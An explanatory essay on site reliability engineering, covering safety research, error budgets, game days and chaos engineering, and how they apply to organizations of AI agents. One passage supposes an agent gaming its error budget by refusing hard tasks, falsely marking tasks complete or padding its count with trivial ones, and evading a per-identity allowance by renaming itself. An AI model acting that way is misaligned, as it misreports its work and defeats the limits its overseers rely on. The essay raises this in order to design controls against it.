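# Site reliability engineering practices and what they offer organizations of AI agents

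## What site reliability engineering is and what it took from safety research

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the use of software engineering methods to run online services, with explicit targets for how reliable each service should be. It began at Google in 2003 and has since spread through the software industry. Its best-known practices are the error budget (a fixed allowance of failure for a team), the game day (a scheduled rehearsal of a failure), chaos engineering (experiments that inject faults into a running system), incident command (one person coordinates the response when something breaks) and the blameless postmortem (a written analysis of the failure, with no punishment for those involved). Some of these came from firefighting, medicine and aviation, where a failure can kill people, and others from software engineers solving their own problems. All of them assume a human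 staff. AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results, can now do much of the same work. It is an open question which of the practices still make sense when they do.

### Why online services fail, and who repairs them

An online service is a program, or more often a large set of programs, that runs on a company's computers and answers requests over a network, such as a search, a payment or an email. It can fail because disks and power supplies break, traffic outgrows the machines, or trouble in one program spreads to others that depend on it. The most common cause of outages, though, is a change to the live system. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE at Google, estimates in the introduction to Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* that such changes cause roughly 70% of outages. He gives no data for the figure,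 which reflects one company's experience.

Engineers take turns being "on call" so that someone can respond if a service fails at any hour. During a shift, which lasts 8 to 12 hours at Google, an engineer carries a pager or phone, and monitoring software sends an alert when a person must act immediately. Google aims for at most two such events per shift, because the engineer needs time to restore normal service, clean up and write a postmortem for each one.

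Companies traditionally gave this work to system administrators, or "operators", and kept them separate from the developers who wrote the software. Developers wanted to release new features, while operators wanted to prevent anything from breaking when they were on call. According to Google, operators defended themselves with launch reviews that could include a check for every problem that had caused an outage in the past. Developers responded by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which escaped review. The arrangement was also expensive because companies needed more operators as traffic grew.

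Treynor Sloss joined Google in 2003 to run a "Production Team" of seven engineers. He had only worked as a software engineer, and he designed the team as one he would want to work in. He hired people who could program and capped their operational work at half of their time, so that they could spend the rest writing software to replace manual tasks. When the operational load exceeded the cap, the excess went back to the developers, which gave them a reason to build systems that needed less attention. He settled the quarrel over change with the error budget. If a service's target is to be available 99.99% of the time, the developers can use the remaining 0.01% for risky launches. This account of the origins doesn't mention aviation, nuclear power or research on accidents. The book's *Preface* even excludes software for nuclear plants, aircraft and medical equipment from its subject.

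### Normal accident theory

The safety research that later reached software goes back to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, where more than half of the reactor core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on the case and published it in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*. In a later summary, *Accidents, Normal*, he traces the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own, but together the failures interacted in a way that nobody had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training.

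Perrow explains such accidents by two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Unlike an assembly line, a chemical plant that heats one stage of its process with waste heat from another has this property. *Tight coupling* means that the system has little slack. Its steps follow a fixed order without delay, substitutes are scarce, and one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and retract a mistaken decision. Perrow argues that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. He calls the resulting accident "normal" because it follows from the system's structure, even if it rarely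 happens.

The two properties also require conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. But when the system is also complex, only the people close to a fault can work out what is happening, so they need to use their own judgment. Perrow found no clear way to resolve this conflict without redesigning the system, and any scheme for responding to incidents has to compromise between the two.

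Perrow applies his theory to only a small share of accidents. He excludes the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which he attributes to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. He considers ordinary component failures vastly more common than "system accidents", and pressure to produce makes these failures even more common.

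### High-reliability organizations

In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, started looking for organizations that did dangerous work every day and had few accidents. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts names the three they began with: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California.

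Despite the steep military hierarchy on aircraft carriers, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to halt flights on seeing a danger. Nobody punished a sailor who turned out to be wrong. Critical settings also involved many people. Each landing aircraft catches a cable, and four engines control how hard the cables pull. Separate teams in separate compartments set each engine for the aircraft's weight and speed, while as many as a dozen people elsewhere on the ship listened to the settings being read out. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft from a setting error.

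Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned findings of this kind into five principles for managers. *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) illustrates them with a case in which the people involved mostly failed to follow them. In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico lit a planned fire to clear 300 acres of dangerous undergrowth. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and did $1 billion of damage.

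- Preoccupation with failure means treating a small lapse as a sign of wider trouble. Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks, and on the first night the crew could not put out the inner edge of its own fire line.
- Reluctance to simplify means distrusting convenient summaries. The crew's leader had rated the difficulty of the burn on the wrong scale, which someone had posted online by mistake, and arrived at "low to moderate" when the right scale would have given "moderate to high".
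- Sensitivity to operations means attention to what is happening at the front line. Officials argued over who would pay for a fresh crew while the fire grew.
- Commitment to resilience means keeping the capacity to recover from errors. The firefighters who stayed on the mountain had worked for close to thirty hours when relief came.
- Deference to expertise means letting a decision go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. At 3 a.m. the leader asked for twenty more firefighters, and the dispatcher replied that the request would have to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven.

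The principles fit the fire well, but Weick and Sutcliffe chose the case knowing how it ended, and anyone who looks for lapses of this sort after a disaster will almost always find them. The research on successful organizations has a similar weakness. Roberts concedes that most of it "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers pick organizations they already believe to be reliable and then describe them. Without a comparison group of less reliable carriers, researchers can't tell which habits made the difference. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Over the same decades, however, the Navy also introduced the angled flight deck, new landing lights and radar control of approaches, so the organization's culture explains only part of the improvement.

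Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the question of whether Perrow or the Berkeley group was right is badly posed, because both sides classified whole industries by impression. Perrow put nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, though none has ever detonated by accident. The Berkeley group treated air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that stayed safe, but engineers had deliberately made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. On this view, engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled a particular design will be. This suits software well, since the people who build a service decide whether a fault in one program will stop the others.

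Leveson and colleagues also object that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A reliable part meets its specification, and it can do so even during an accident. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, were reliable in this sense because they followed their training.

### Resilience engineering

A third group of researchers studied how people keep a system working when things don't go as planned, and called their field resilience engineering. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods, Sidney Dekker and the physician Richard Cook drew their cases from aviation, space flight, hospitals and factories. The field starts from the idea that failure results from the same adaptations people need to cope with a complex world, according to the publisher's summary of Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson (2006), *Resilience Engineering Concepts and Precepts*. People adjust constantly, with limited time and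 resources, and their adjustments are always approximate but usually work.

*The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (Hollnagel, 2009) defines a resilient system as one that can adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance so that it keeps performing as required. The cornerstones are knowing what to expect, what to look for, what to do and what has just happened. Resilience engineering overlaps with the Berkeley work, and a chapter on aviation, *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, describes it as a kind of "action agenda" for that work.

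The safety text that mattered most to software is Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), which makes eighteen points about patient safety in a few pages. Cook argues that hazardous systems build up layers of defense, so a single fault rarely causes a catastrophe and several must coincide. Small faults are always present, because removing all of them would cost too much and because the mix of faults keeps changing. The system is therefore always partly broken, and it keeps running because the people in it adapt from moment to moment. After an accident, investigators know the outcome, so the warning signs look far plainer to them than they did to anyone at the time.

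Cook concludes from this that searching for a single "root cause" is a mistake and mainly serves a social need to blame someone. He adds that remedies that block the supposed cause often make things worse because they add complexity. He offers these claims from experience and presents no data for them. They are also hard to test, because an investigator who looks for several contributing faults will generally find several.

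### How the ideas reached software

John Allspaw, an engineer, was the main person who brought safety research into web operations. He managed operations at the photo site Flickr and moved in 2010 to Etsy, an online marketplace. On his blog Kitchen Soap, he recommended *How Complex Systems Fail* as required reading for anyone in web operations. His one reservation concerned Cook's warning that change introduces new kinds of failure. Allspaw saw operators using it to refuse all change when they should have been helping developers make each change less risky. At first he also defended the "5 Whys", a technique in which investigators keep asking why until they reach an underlying cause, but he later added a note to the post withdrawing his support.

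Cook let Allspaw include the paper in *Web Operations*, a book for practitioners. In 2011 Allspaw introduced the rest of the field to the same readers in a post called *Resilience Engineering*. He took Dekker and Woods's advice to treat "human error" as the start of an investigation, and concluded that engineers who expect to lose their jobs over a mistake will not explain how they came to make it. He also noted the obvious difference between the fields, that a website outage does not usually kill anyone. In a talk eight years later, Allspaw (2019) was still correcting the common misreading that resilience is a feature software can have. On his account, it is something an organization does.

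Firefighting was a separate influence. Jesse Robbins trained as a firefighter before he designed Amazon's GameDay exercises in the early 2000s, and *Learning to Embrace Failure*, a published discussion among Robbins, Krishnan and colleagues, traces the program to that training. Tom Limoncelli, who moderated the discussion, wrote in a 2012 post on the blog Everything Sysadmin that Google had run its own version since 2006 but said nothing about it publicly until the discussion appeared. The introduction to the discussion presents all of this as resilience engineering. That field gave game days a theory after they already existed, but it is doubtful that they originated there, because its founding book came out in 2006, the year Robbins left Amazon.

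Netflix causes failures deliberately for another reason, one that doesn't depend on safety research. *The Antifragile Organization*, an article on the company's practice, starts from the fact that cloud data centers consist of cheap, unreliable hardware outside the customer's control. Since the machines will fail anyway, engineers may as well cause some failures themselves and observe the results.

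Google compared itself with older industries only in retrospect. *Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, a chapter in its book, draws on interviews with a dozen Google engineers about their earlier careers. A former submarine engineer described live drills two or three days a week in which the crew broke real equipment under controlled conditions. A former lifeguard described staged drownings and paperwork every time a lifeguard's feet touched the water. These practices clearly resemble Google's own drills and postmortems, but it is less clear whether Google copied any of them. The chapter suggests only that older industries "likely inspired some" of Google's practices.

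| Practice | Documented ancestor | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Error budget | The dispute between developers and operators at Google | Invention within software |
| Game day | Firefighter training, through Robbins at Amazon | Borrowing, with resilience engineering as a later justification |
| Chaos engineering | Unreliable cloud hardware at Netflix | Parallel invention |
| Incident command | Fire services, where an incident commander takes charge of an escaped fire; Robbins followed similar principles at Amazon | Borrowing |
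| Blameless postmortem | Accident analysis in medicine and aviation, through Cook, Dekker and Allspaw | Mixed: web teams already held postmortems, and borrowed the reasons for not punishing people |

Unlike the other practices, the error budget conflicts with the safety research. Roberts repeats Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organization, which include that it cannot easily trade safety against capacity and that it avoids learning its main task by trial and error, since "the first error will be the last trial". A team with an error budget deliberately makes that trade and learns by trial and error. Google's stated reason is that most of its products put no lives directly at risk. By Rochlin's criteria, then, a typical online service is not a high-reliability organization. An organization cannot assume that an error budget still suits it if it gives agents work with graver consequences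 than a failed web search.

### An organization of AI agents

In an organization of AI agents, agents do the jobs employees would otherwise do, while people set the goals and limits. An online shop might run its payment software this way. One agent writes a change, another reviews it, a third deploys it to the servers, and a fourth monitors the service and can order a rollback, which returns the software to its earlier version. A human manager reads a daily summary. If the change contained a mistake that charged some customers twice whenever a payment was slow, the reviewing agent could overlook it, and the deploying agent could put it on every server within minutes. The monitoring agent would see a healthy service, because every request would still get a prompt answer.

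A human team could make each of these errors. Four properties of agents change how likely they are and what can prevent them.

All four agents may be copies of one model, and a second reviewer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Perrow lists "common-mode connections", in which several parts depend on one shared element, among the marks of a complex system. Leveson and colleagues give the Challenger launch as an example. The shuttle's booster had a primary seal and a backup, but the failure of one led to the failure of the other, and having a backup had persuaded managers that it was safe to launch in cold weather. On the carriers, separate teams set the arresting engines to avoid this kind of shared failure. Different instructions may make two copies of a model disagree more often, but how much more would need to be measured.

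An agent also has no lasting memory unless someone provides it. It starts each task with its training, its instructions and whatever files or notes it can open. Aircraft carriers have a similar problem, because almost the entire crew of a ship changes every forty months or so. Rochlin and colleagues found that crews stayed competent because long-serving petty officers moved between similar vessels, many newcomers had served on other carriers, and replacements arrived continually and trained on the job beside people who knew the ship. They saw higher risks to crew and equipment on a carrier that had lost two weeks of preparation to save money. Agents have the equivalent of complete turnover at every task, so the organization has to build a substitute for the petty officers. That will most likely include transcripts, the stored records of an agent's messages and actions.

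In Perrow's terms, a faster system is more tightly coupled, because less time passes between one failure and the next. Engineers in Google's interviews had seen the US nuclear Navy and the British nuclear industry draw opposite conclusions from this. The Navy avoided automation, partly out of concern that a computer could make a large and irreparable mistake too quickly. The British industry had a rule of thumb that any response needed in less than thirty minutes must be automatic, which left people only the slower decisions.

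Finally, a promise not to punish an agent may accomplish nothing. The sailor who halts flights and the engineer who admits a mistake need that promise because they have a job, a rank or a reputation to lose. An agent has none of these, so its candor has to come from its developer's training and its operator's instructions. Those can change overnight, because an operator who rewrites the shared instructions, or a developer who releases a new version of the model, changes how every copy that uses it behaves.

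## Error budgets and whether agent failures can be counted in them

An error budget works if the team can recognize each failure and the failures are similar enough to add together. Failed web requests roughly meet both conditions, but failures in AI agents' work often meet neither.

### From indicator to release freeze

A team starts by choosing a service level indicator (SLI), which measures some aspect of quality that users notice. Google usually uses the share of requests that succeed, according to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in its 2016 book. Minutes of downtime mean little for a service with machines around the world, because some part of it is nearly always working. The team then sets a service level objective (SLO), the value that the indicator should reach over some period. The error budget is 1 minus the objective. In an example from *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018),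 a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and has an objective of 99.9% is allowed 1,000 errors. Measured in time, the same objective allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage over 30 days (0.1% of 43,200 minutes).

Google sets objectives below 100% because each further gain in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. Users also stop noticing the gains, since someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a service at 99.99% from one at 99.999%. In one of Google's examples, a service with $1 million in revenue gains $900 by moving from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. Google treats the objective as a maximum as well as a minimum, because a team that beats it by a wide margin has given up features or savings to do so.

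Monitoring software then tracks how quickly the service is using its budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the rate the objective permits, so at a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly as long as the period. A 30-day period has 720 hours, so one hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget. The thresholds below follow Google's *Alerting on SLOs*.

| Burn rate | Failing requests (99.9% objective) | Time until the budget runs out | Recommended response |
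|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30 days | A ticket for working hours, once three days have used 10% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 5 days | A page to the on-call engineer, once six hours have used 5% |
| 14.4 | 1.44% | 50 hours | A page, once an hour has used 2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 43 minutes | A page after about 52 seconds, when 2% has gone |

A simpler rule would send an alert whenever the error rate reaches 0.1% for ten minutes, but one such episode uses only 0.02% of the monthly budget. An engineer could get 144 of these alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the objective.

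A written policy sets out in advance what happens when the budget runs out. In Thurgood's example policy for an imaginary game service, if the service has used more than its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back within its objective. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a postmortem. The team can keep building features if the cause lay elsewhere, such as a company-wide network fault. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer. Thurgood adds that the halt is not a punishment. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that an outage that uses up a month's budget in one day would freeze releases for a month, and suggests that a team that cannot accept this should at least release far more slowly.

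### The budget and the safety boundary

The organizations the Berkeley researchers studied worked to a "failure-free" standard, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*. SRE deliberately gave up that standard. Its goal "is no longer 'zero outages'", according to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes how organizations come to have accidents that nobody chose to risk. He pictures everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges. At one edge the company goes broke, at another the staff have more work than they can bear, and at the third an accident happens. People keep making small changes to how they work. Managers push away from the economic edge and staff push away from overload, so the changes add up to a steady drift toward the accident edge. Surfing Complexity's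 *SRE, CSE, and the safety boundary* points out that nobody can know exactly where the accident edge is, so people steer by where they believe it to be.

The drift is hard to notice in a system with several layers of protection, because breaking one layer has no visible effect. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for cargo, scheduling and ship operations had each economized on their own part, and none of them could see the combined effect.

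An error budget can't detect this kind of drift because it only counts failures that have already reached users. If a service's backups stopped working last month, that failure uses none of the budget until someone needs them. An error budget policy may even speed up the drift, since an unspent budget is a reason to release faster.

Google's defense is that teams take such risks anyway. Without a budget, developers and operators settle into an informal balance, and nobody can show that it reflects more than "the negotiating skills of the engineers involved". If both sides agree on a number beforehand, they can at least argue about evidence. Rasmussen's advice partly supports this. He expected people to respond to a wider safety margin by taking more risk, and he thought safety campaigns worked only as long as someone kept up the pressure. He thought the most promising approach was to identify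 the boundary explicitly and make it visible to the people working near it. Working close to a known limit could be safer than relying on a wide margin that people gradually use up.

But an SLO marks the point where users lose patience, and engineers can lose control of a system long before or after that. The difference hardly matters for a search engine that returns a few too many errors, but it can be large for a payment system. Stating a tolerance is still better than leaving it unspoken, but it doesn't replace testing the protections directly, which is one purpose of chaos engineering.

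### What counts as a failed task

A web server reports most of its failures itself, with an error code. An agent that books the wrong flight reports success.

Companies have started to write indicators for agents. Microsoft (2026) announced a toolkit that includes SLOs and error budgets for them, and a draft specification, Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), proposes default targets. An agent should complete 99.5% of its tasks, choose the right tool in 99.9% of its calls, cost no more than 50 cents per task on average and comply with policy 100% of the time. These defaults are the same for an agent that answers questions as for one that deletes databases.

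The draft also shows that error-budget arithmetic carries over awkwardly to agents. A target of 100% leaves a budget of zero, which the draft's rules treat as exhausted before the agent has broken any policy. The burn-rate formula also mistakenly divides the permitted error rate by the number of seconds in the period, so an agent that fails at exactly the permitted rate over 30 days gets a burn rate of 2,592,000 instead of the 1 required by the draft's own definition.

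Someone also has to decide whether each task succeeded. If a task should leave a definite result, a program can check for it. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests travel-booking agents by looking for a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name, regardless of what the agent reported. This kind of check uses few resources and doesn't need a second model to judge the result, but it works only when someone can specify the correct result in advance. For a diagnosis or a code review, human reviewers or a second language model usually have to judge the work.

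The judge's mistakes can outnumber the agent's. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks and gets 100 of them wrong, which is exactly the budget for a 99.9% objective. A judge that wrongly rejects 1% of good work will report about 1,000 more failures, and the team will freeze releases even though the agent met its objective. A judge that misses half of the real failures makes an agent at 99.8% look like one at 99.9%.

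Errors of this sort occur even in published tests. Earlier reviewers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service requests. When Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the agents' accuracy rose. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because the faulty reference answers had penalized agents that were confident and right.

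Failures that nobody reports are even harder to count. Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that an agent's results can pass validation checks and still be badly wrong. To find such failures, people can review a random sample of the tasks the agent marked as complete, compare its records with independent ones, such as a bank's list of charges, or mix in tasks with known answers. Google does something similar for services with few users by generating artificial requests, but warns that these can hide a fault if they succeed while real requests fail.

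Another approach is to give agents work where mistakes are easy to see. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026) describes how Malhotra's team at Anthropic does this with software tests. An agent may turn a disabled test back on, because if that is a mistake, the test will fail. Only the engineer on call may turn a test off, because a mistake there would leave every check passing while a bug went into production.

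### The arithmetic of agent reliability

High objectives are hard to meet on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any wrong step ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task with a probability of 0.99^50, or about 60%. To complete 99.9% of such tasks, it could make only about one error in 50,000 steps. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. If it caught and repaired four out of five errors, it would complete about 90% of the tasks, as would a model that made a fifth as many errors and repaired none.

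An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. An agent that fails every time on 1% of its tasks uses the same error budget as one that fails 1% of the time on all of them. A team can avoid the first agent's failures by no longer giving it those tasks, but it can't avoid the second agent's failures this way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore treats an agent as reliable on a task only if it succeeds on every repeated run. Gupta cites an earlier finding that agents with a 60% success rate on single attempts may succeed consistently across several attempts only 25% of the time.

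Rabanser and colleagues measured this over time by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. They ran each task five times. To separate consistency from accuracy, they scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, as does one that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. They then averaged consistency with robustness to changed conditions and with how well the agent's confidence predicted its results.

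Accuracy rose much faster than this combined score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with timeouts and faulty tool responses, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Recent models' confidence estimates were more accurate on average, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures. A team therefore can't count on an agent to flag the tasks it is about to get wrong. The study tested one agent design on each of two benchmarks, so other designs could give different results.

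High objectives also require a lot of evidence. If an agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 runs. A team therefore needs that many runs without a failure before it can claim a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs, and an objective of 99.99% would take 30,000 runs without a failure.

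Benchmarks involve far fewer than 3,000 runs. Five runs on each of the 26 sound airline tasks make 130, and even a perfect score would support a claim of only about 97.7% reliability. The rate they can support is lower still, because five attempts at one task provide less information than attempts at five different tasks. At Microsoft's default of 50 cents a task, 3,000 runs would cost $1,500, but checking the results may cost far more. The runs and checks must also be repeated whenever the model or its instructions change.

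Live work has a related problem when there is little of it. In Google's example, a service that gets ten requests an hour is allowed seven failures in 30 days at a 99.9% target, and each one uses 13.9% of the budget. An agent that does 20 long tasks a day completes 600 in that time. The same target allows it 0.6 of a failure, so its first failure exceeds the budget. A 95% target sounds much less impressive, but it permits 30 failures, and the team could actually manage by it.

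### Failures that cannot be summed

Google recognized that even ordinary services have failures that don't belong in the same total. A contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures annoys people, but one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else can destroy users' trust. Google is right that the whole service should then be taken down while engineers fix the fault, even though this lowers its measured availability.

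An error budget would have badly understated a failure caused by an agent at Anthropic. Malhotra recounts that the agent was deleting computing jobs it believed were no longer useful when a filter in its command came out empty, so the command matched every job. In 90 seconds, the command deleted about 200 workloads belonging to roughly 20 engineers, including some long training runs. A budget that counts tasks would count this as one failure, or a thousandth of an allowance of 1,000.

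Giving severe failures more weight is of limited help, because the weight multiplies a probability that nobody has measured. Suppose small errors occur in 1% of tasks and cost $1 each, while one task in 100,000 causes a loss of $10 million. On average, the small errors cost one cent per task and the rare failure costs $100 per task. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from a failure that 3,000 test runs would have a 97% chance of missing.

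Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for this reason and treat it as a hard constraint. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise keeps every measure separate, and the evaluator sets a minimum for each before testing begins. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) instead proposes an error budget for agents that adds up invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns along with ordinary failures. Under that budget, a month with few cost overruns leaves more room for policy breaches, which is hard to defend if a breach can expose someone's medical records.

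Copies of one model are a problem for error budgets even when each failure is small, because they can all fail together. If 1,000 copies each do one task a day with a 99.9% objective, they complete 30,000 tasks in 30 days and may fail 30 of them. Independent failures at that rate would occur about once a day. If the copies share a weakness, they could instead work for nearly three years without a failure and then all fail on the day a supplier changes its date format. The long-run average is the same, but that one day uses about 33 months of budget. A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because a thousand copies working under the same conditions are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

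Agents can also pass mistakes to one another. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that combines failures that occurred separately. One agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in a shared store. Other agents read the record and lock accounts across the company, while every agent looks healthy on its own dashboard. The researchers recommend using different base models for critical work and limiting how far groups of agents can affect one another.

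For services with very high availability objectives, Google advises releasing changes to a small share of users first. At 99.999% availability, a complete outage uses up a month's error budget in 26 seconds, before anyone can respond. If a faulty change reaches only 1% of users at first, using up the budget takes 43 minutes. Operators can likewise introduce new instructions or a new model version to 1% of their agents first. This catches faults introduced by a change, but not a weakness that every copy has had from the start.

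An agent might also game its error budget if its training or instructions reward it for having budget left. It could turn down difficult tasks, mark doubtful ones as complete, or generate trivial tasks to lower its failure rate. Ten failures in 1,000 tasks is a rate of 1%, but another 9,000 trivial tasks with no failures would lower it to 0.1%. Human teams face the same temptation, and Thurgood's policy requires a team to work on reliability if misclassified errors have hidden a missed objective.

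The remedy is to prevent the agent from altering the measurement. Malhotra points out that if an agent can choose the name on its requests, it can use up the allowance for "Sachin" and then continue as "Sachin two". His team therefore routes every request through a separate program, which attaches an identity that the agent can't edit.

### Budgets as limits on autonomy

A release freeze works on human developers because they want to release things and must improve reliability before they can. An agent has no such stake, and halting new versions doesn't stop the current one from failing. Telukunta and colleagues therefore propose letting an agent do more on its own while plenty of its error budget remains, and requiring more human review as the budget shrinks. Microsoft's draft offers several responses to an exhausted budget, including slowing the agent and cutting it off, but the default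 is only an alert. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a broader "autonomy budget". For each possible plan, an organization would take the expected value of the work and subtract the computing cost, the expected loss from failures and the human attention required. It would then choose the plan with the most left over, within fixed security limits.

There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. Telukunta and colleagues write that they have run their mechanisms at a very large company, but their three published studies classify public records of failures, tools and deployments. None compares agents under the autonomy rule with agents outside it. Google uses error budgets more modestly, considering the state of a service's budget when it judges an action that an agent proposes.

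The autonomy rule also has two awkward consequences. If many copies fail together, they all lose their autonomy at once, and their work goes to human reviewers during the incident. With a rolling 30-day window, an agent regains its autonomy once the old failures drop out of the count, even if no one has fixed the cause.

Caps on actions are simpler and are the best-documented limits. After the deletions at Anthropic, a neighboring team wrote software that rejects deletions beyond a fixed number per hour for each type of resource and each section of the computing cluster. The allowance refills with time. People can override the cap in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that such a cap would have stopped the runaway command after a few tens of workloads. Written guidance is less dependable. He reports that one such sentence in an instruction file works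 about 80% of the time.

Unlike an error budget, a cap on deletions doesn't require anyone to judge whether a deletion was a mistake, and it takes effect before anyone notices a mistake. It has to be low enough that the damage it allows is tolerable. Nobody can restore a running job once it is deleted, so Malhotra would have a person approve any deletion beyond the cap, however good the agent's record.

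## Game days and chaos engineering

An error budget doesn't show when a protection has stopped working, such as a cap on deletions that some deletions can bypass. A team can discover the flaw in a real emergency or by deliberately causing a small one. Software companies do the latter through game days, which train and test people and their procedures, and chaos experiments, which test a specific claim about a running system, such as "customers can still watch films when the recommendations fail".

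Game days and chaos engineering overlap because many game days break real machines. USENIX's *GameDay*, a report on a talk by Jesse Robbins, defines the exercise as large-scale fault injection. But a game day is meant to make staff better at their jobs, while a chaos experiment tests whether a claim is true.

### Game days at Amazon and Google

A few months before a GameDay, Robbins told everyone at Amazon that a data center might go down, but not which one or exactly when. He expected them to use the time to remove every weak point whose failure would stop a service. Then, as he recalls in a discussion in Communications of the ACM, his team cut the power to a real facility and let people follow their procedures. For one exercise, he used his firefighter training to write a minute-by-minute timetable of a fire, and the organizers posed as facilities staff and phoned in updates.

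Google's program, called Disaster Recovery Testing or DiRT, began in 2006 with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. It grew into an annual event that runs around the clock for 72 to 96 hours and involves hundreds of engineers. Kripa Krishnan, who ran it, says the big problems generally surface on the first day and signs of exhaustion show by the end of the third. Google tests exhaustion on purpose, because a real disaster may leave nobody to take over when a shift ends. The organizers also bar key experts and leaders from some exercises, which reveals what only those people know how to do.

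*Weathering the Unexpected*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes a simulated earthquake near Google's California headquarters. The organizers took down a data center and disconnected the headquarters. Some teams had moved their services from the data center to their own workstations, which were now cut off too. The outage also broke the login systems and locked most teams out of their computers. One system for approving internal requests moved successfully to another site, but it was useless there because everyone who could approve requests or change the list of approvers was at headquarters.

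In another exercise, a data center had to run on generators for a long time and needed a large amount of diesel. The staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on his own credit card. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this problem or the problems with the emergency communications plan. Only one person managed to find and follow that plan in the first drill. More than 100 people did in the next one, and the organizers then discovered that the conference line held only 40.

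Google's DiRT exercises have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Google therefore requires a technical review of each test and a plan for reversing it, and a command center monitors all the tests and can step in. Owners can skip a test they already know their service would fail, since the outage would teach them nothing. Even so, one exercise shut down the building that housed the paging system. When engineers restored it, thousands of alerts went out at once, and nobody could tell the real ones from the staged ones.

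### From Chaos Monkey to controlled experiments

Netflix started with a narrower problem, the unreliable cloud machines it rents from Amazon. Its program Chaos Monkey shuts down some of these machines at random while they are serving customers. Netflix (2011) compares this to puncturing your own tire in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to check that the spare is inflated and that you remember how to fit it. The program runs only during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Netflix then planned a "Simian Army" of similar programs, including Latency Monkey, which adds delays, and Chaos Gorilla, which simulates the loss of a whole Amazon availability zone.

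Chaos Monkey influenced what engineers built, because a service that couldn't survive the loss of one machine would soon fail in front of its owners. But it was more of a constant threat than an experiment, since it had no control group. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), first published in a magazine in 2016, set out a proper experimental method with four principles: state an expectation about the system's normal behavior, use faults that occur in the real world, run the experiment on the live system, and automate it to run repeatedly.

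Netflix ran its experiments on the live system, despite the apparent risk, because the system was too large to copy in full and a test copy always differs from the original in some way. Automating the experiments is useful because their results go out of date. Netflix engineers changed the live system hundreds of times a day, and any change could undo a protection that had worked the day before.

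### A chaos experiment step by step

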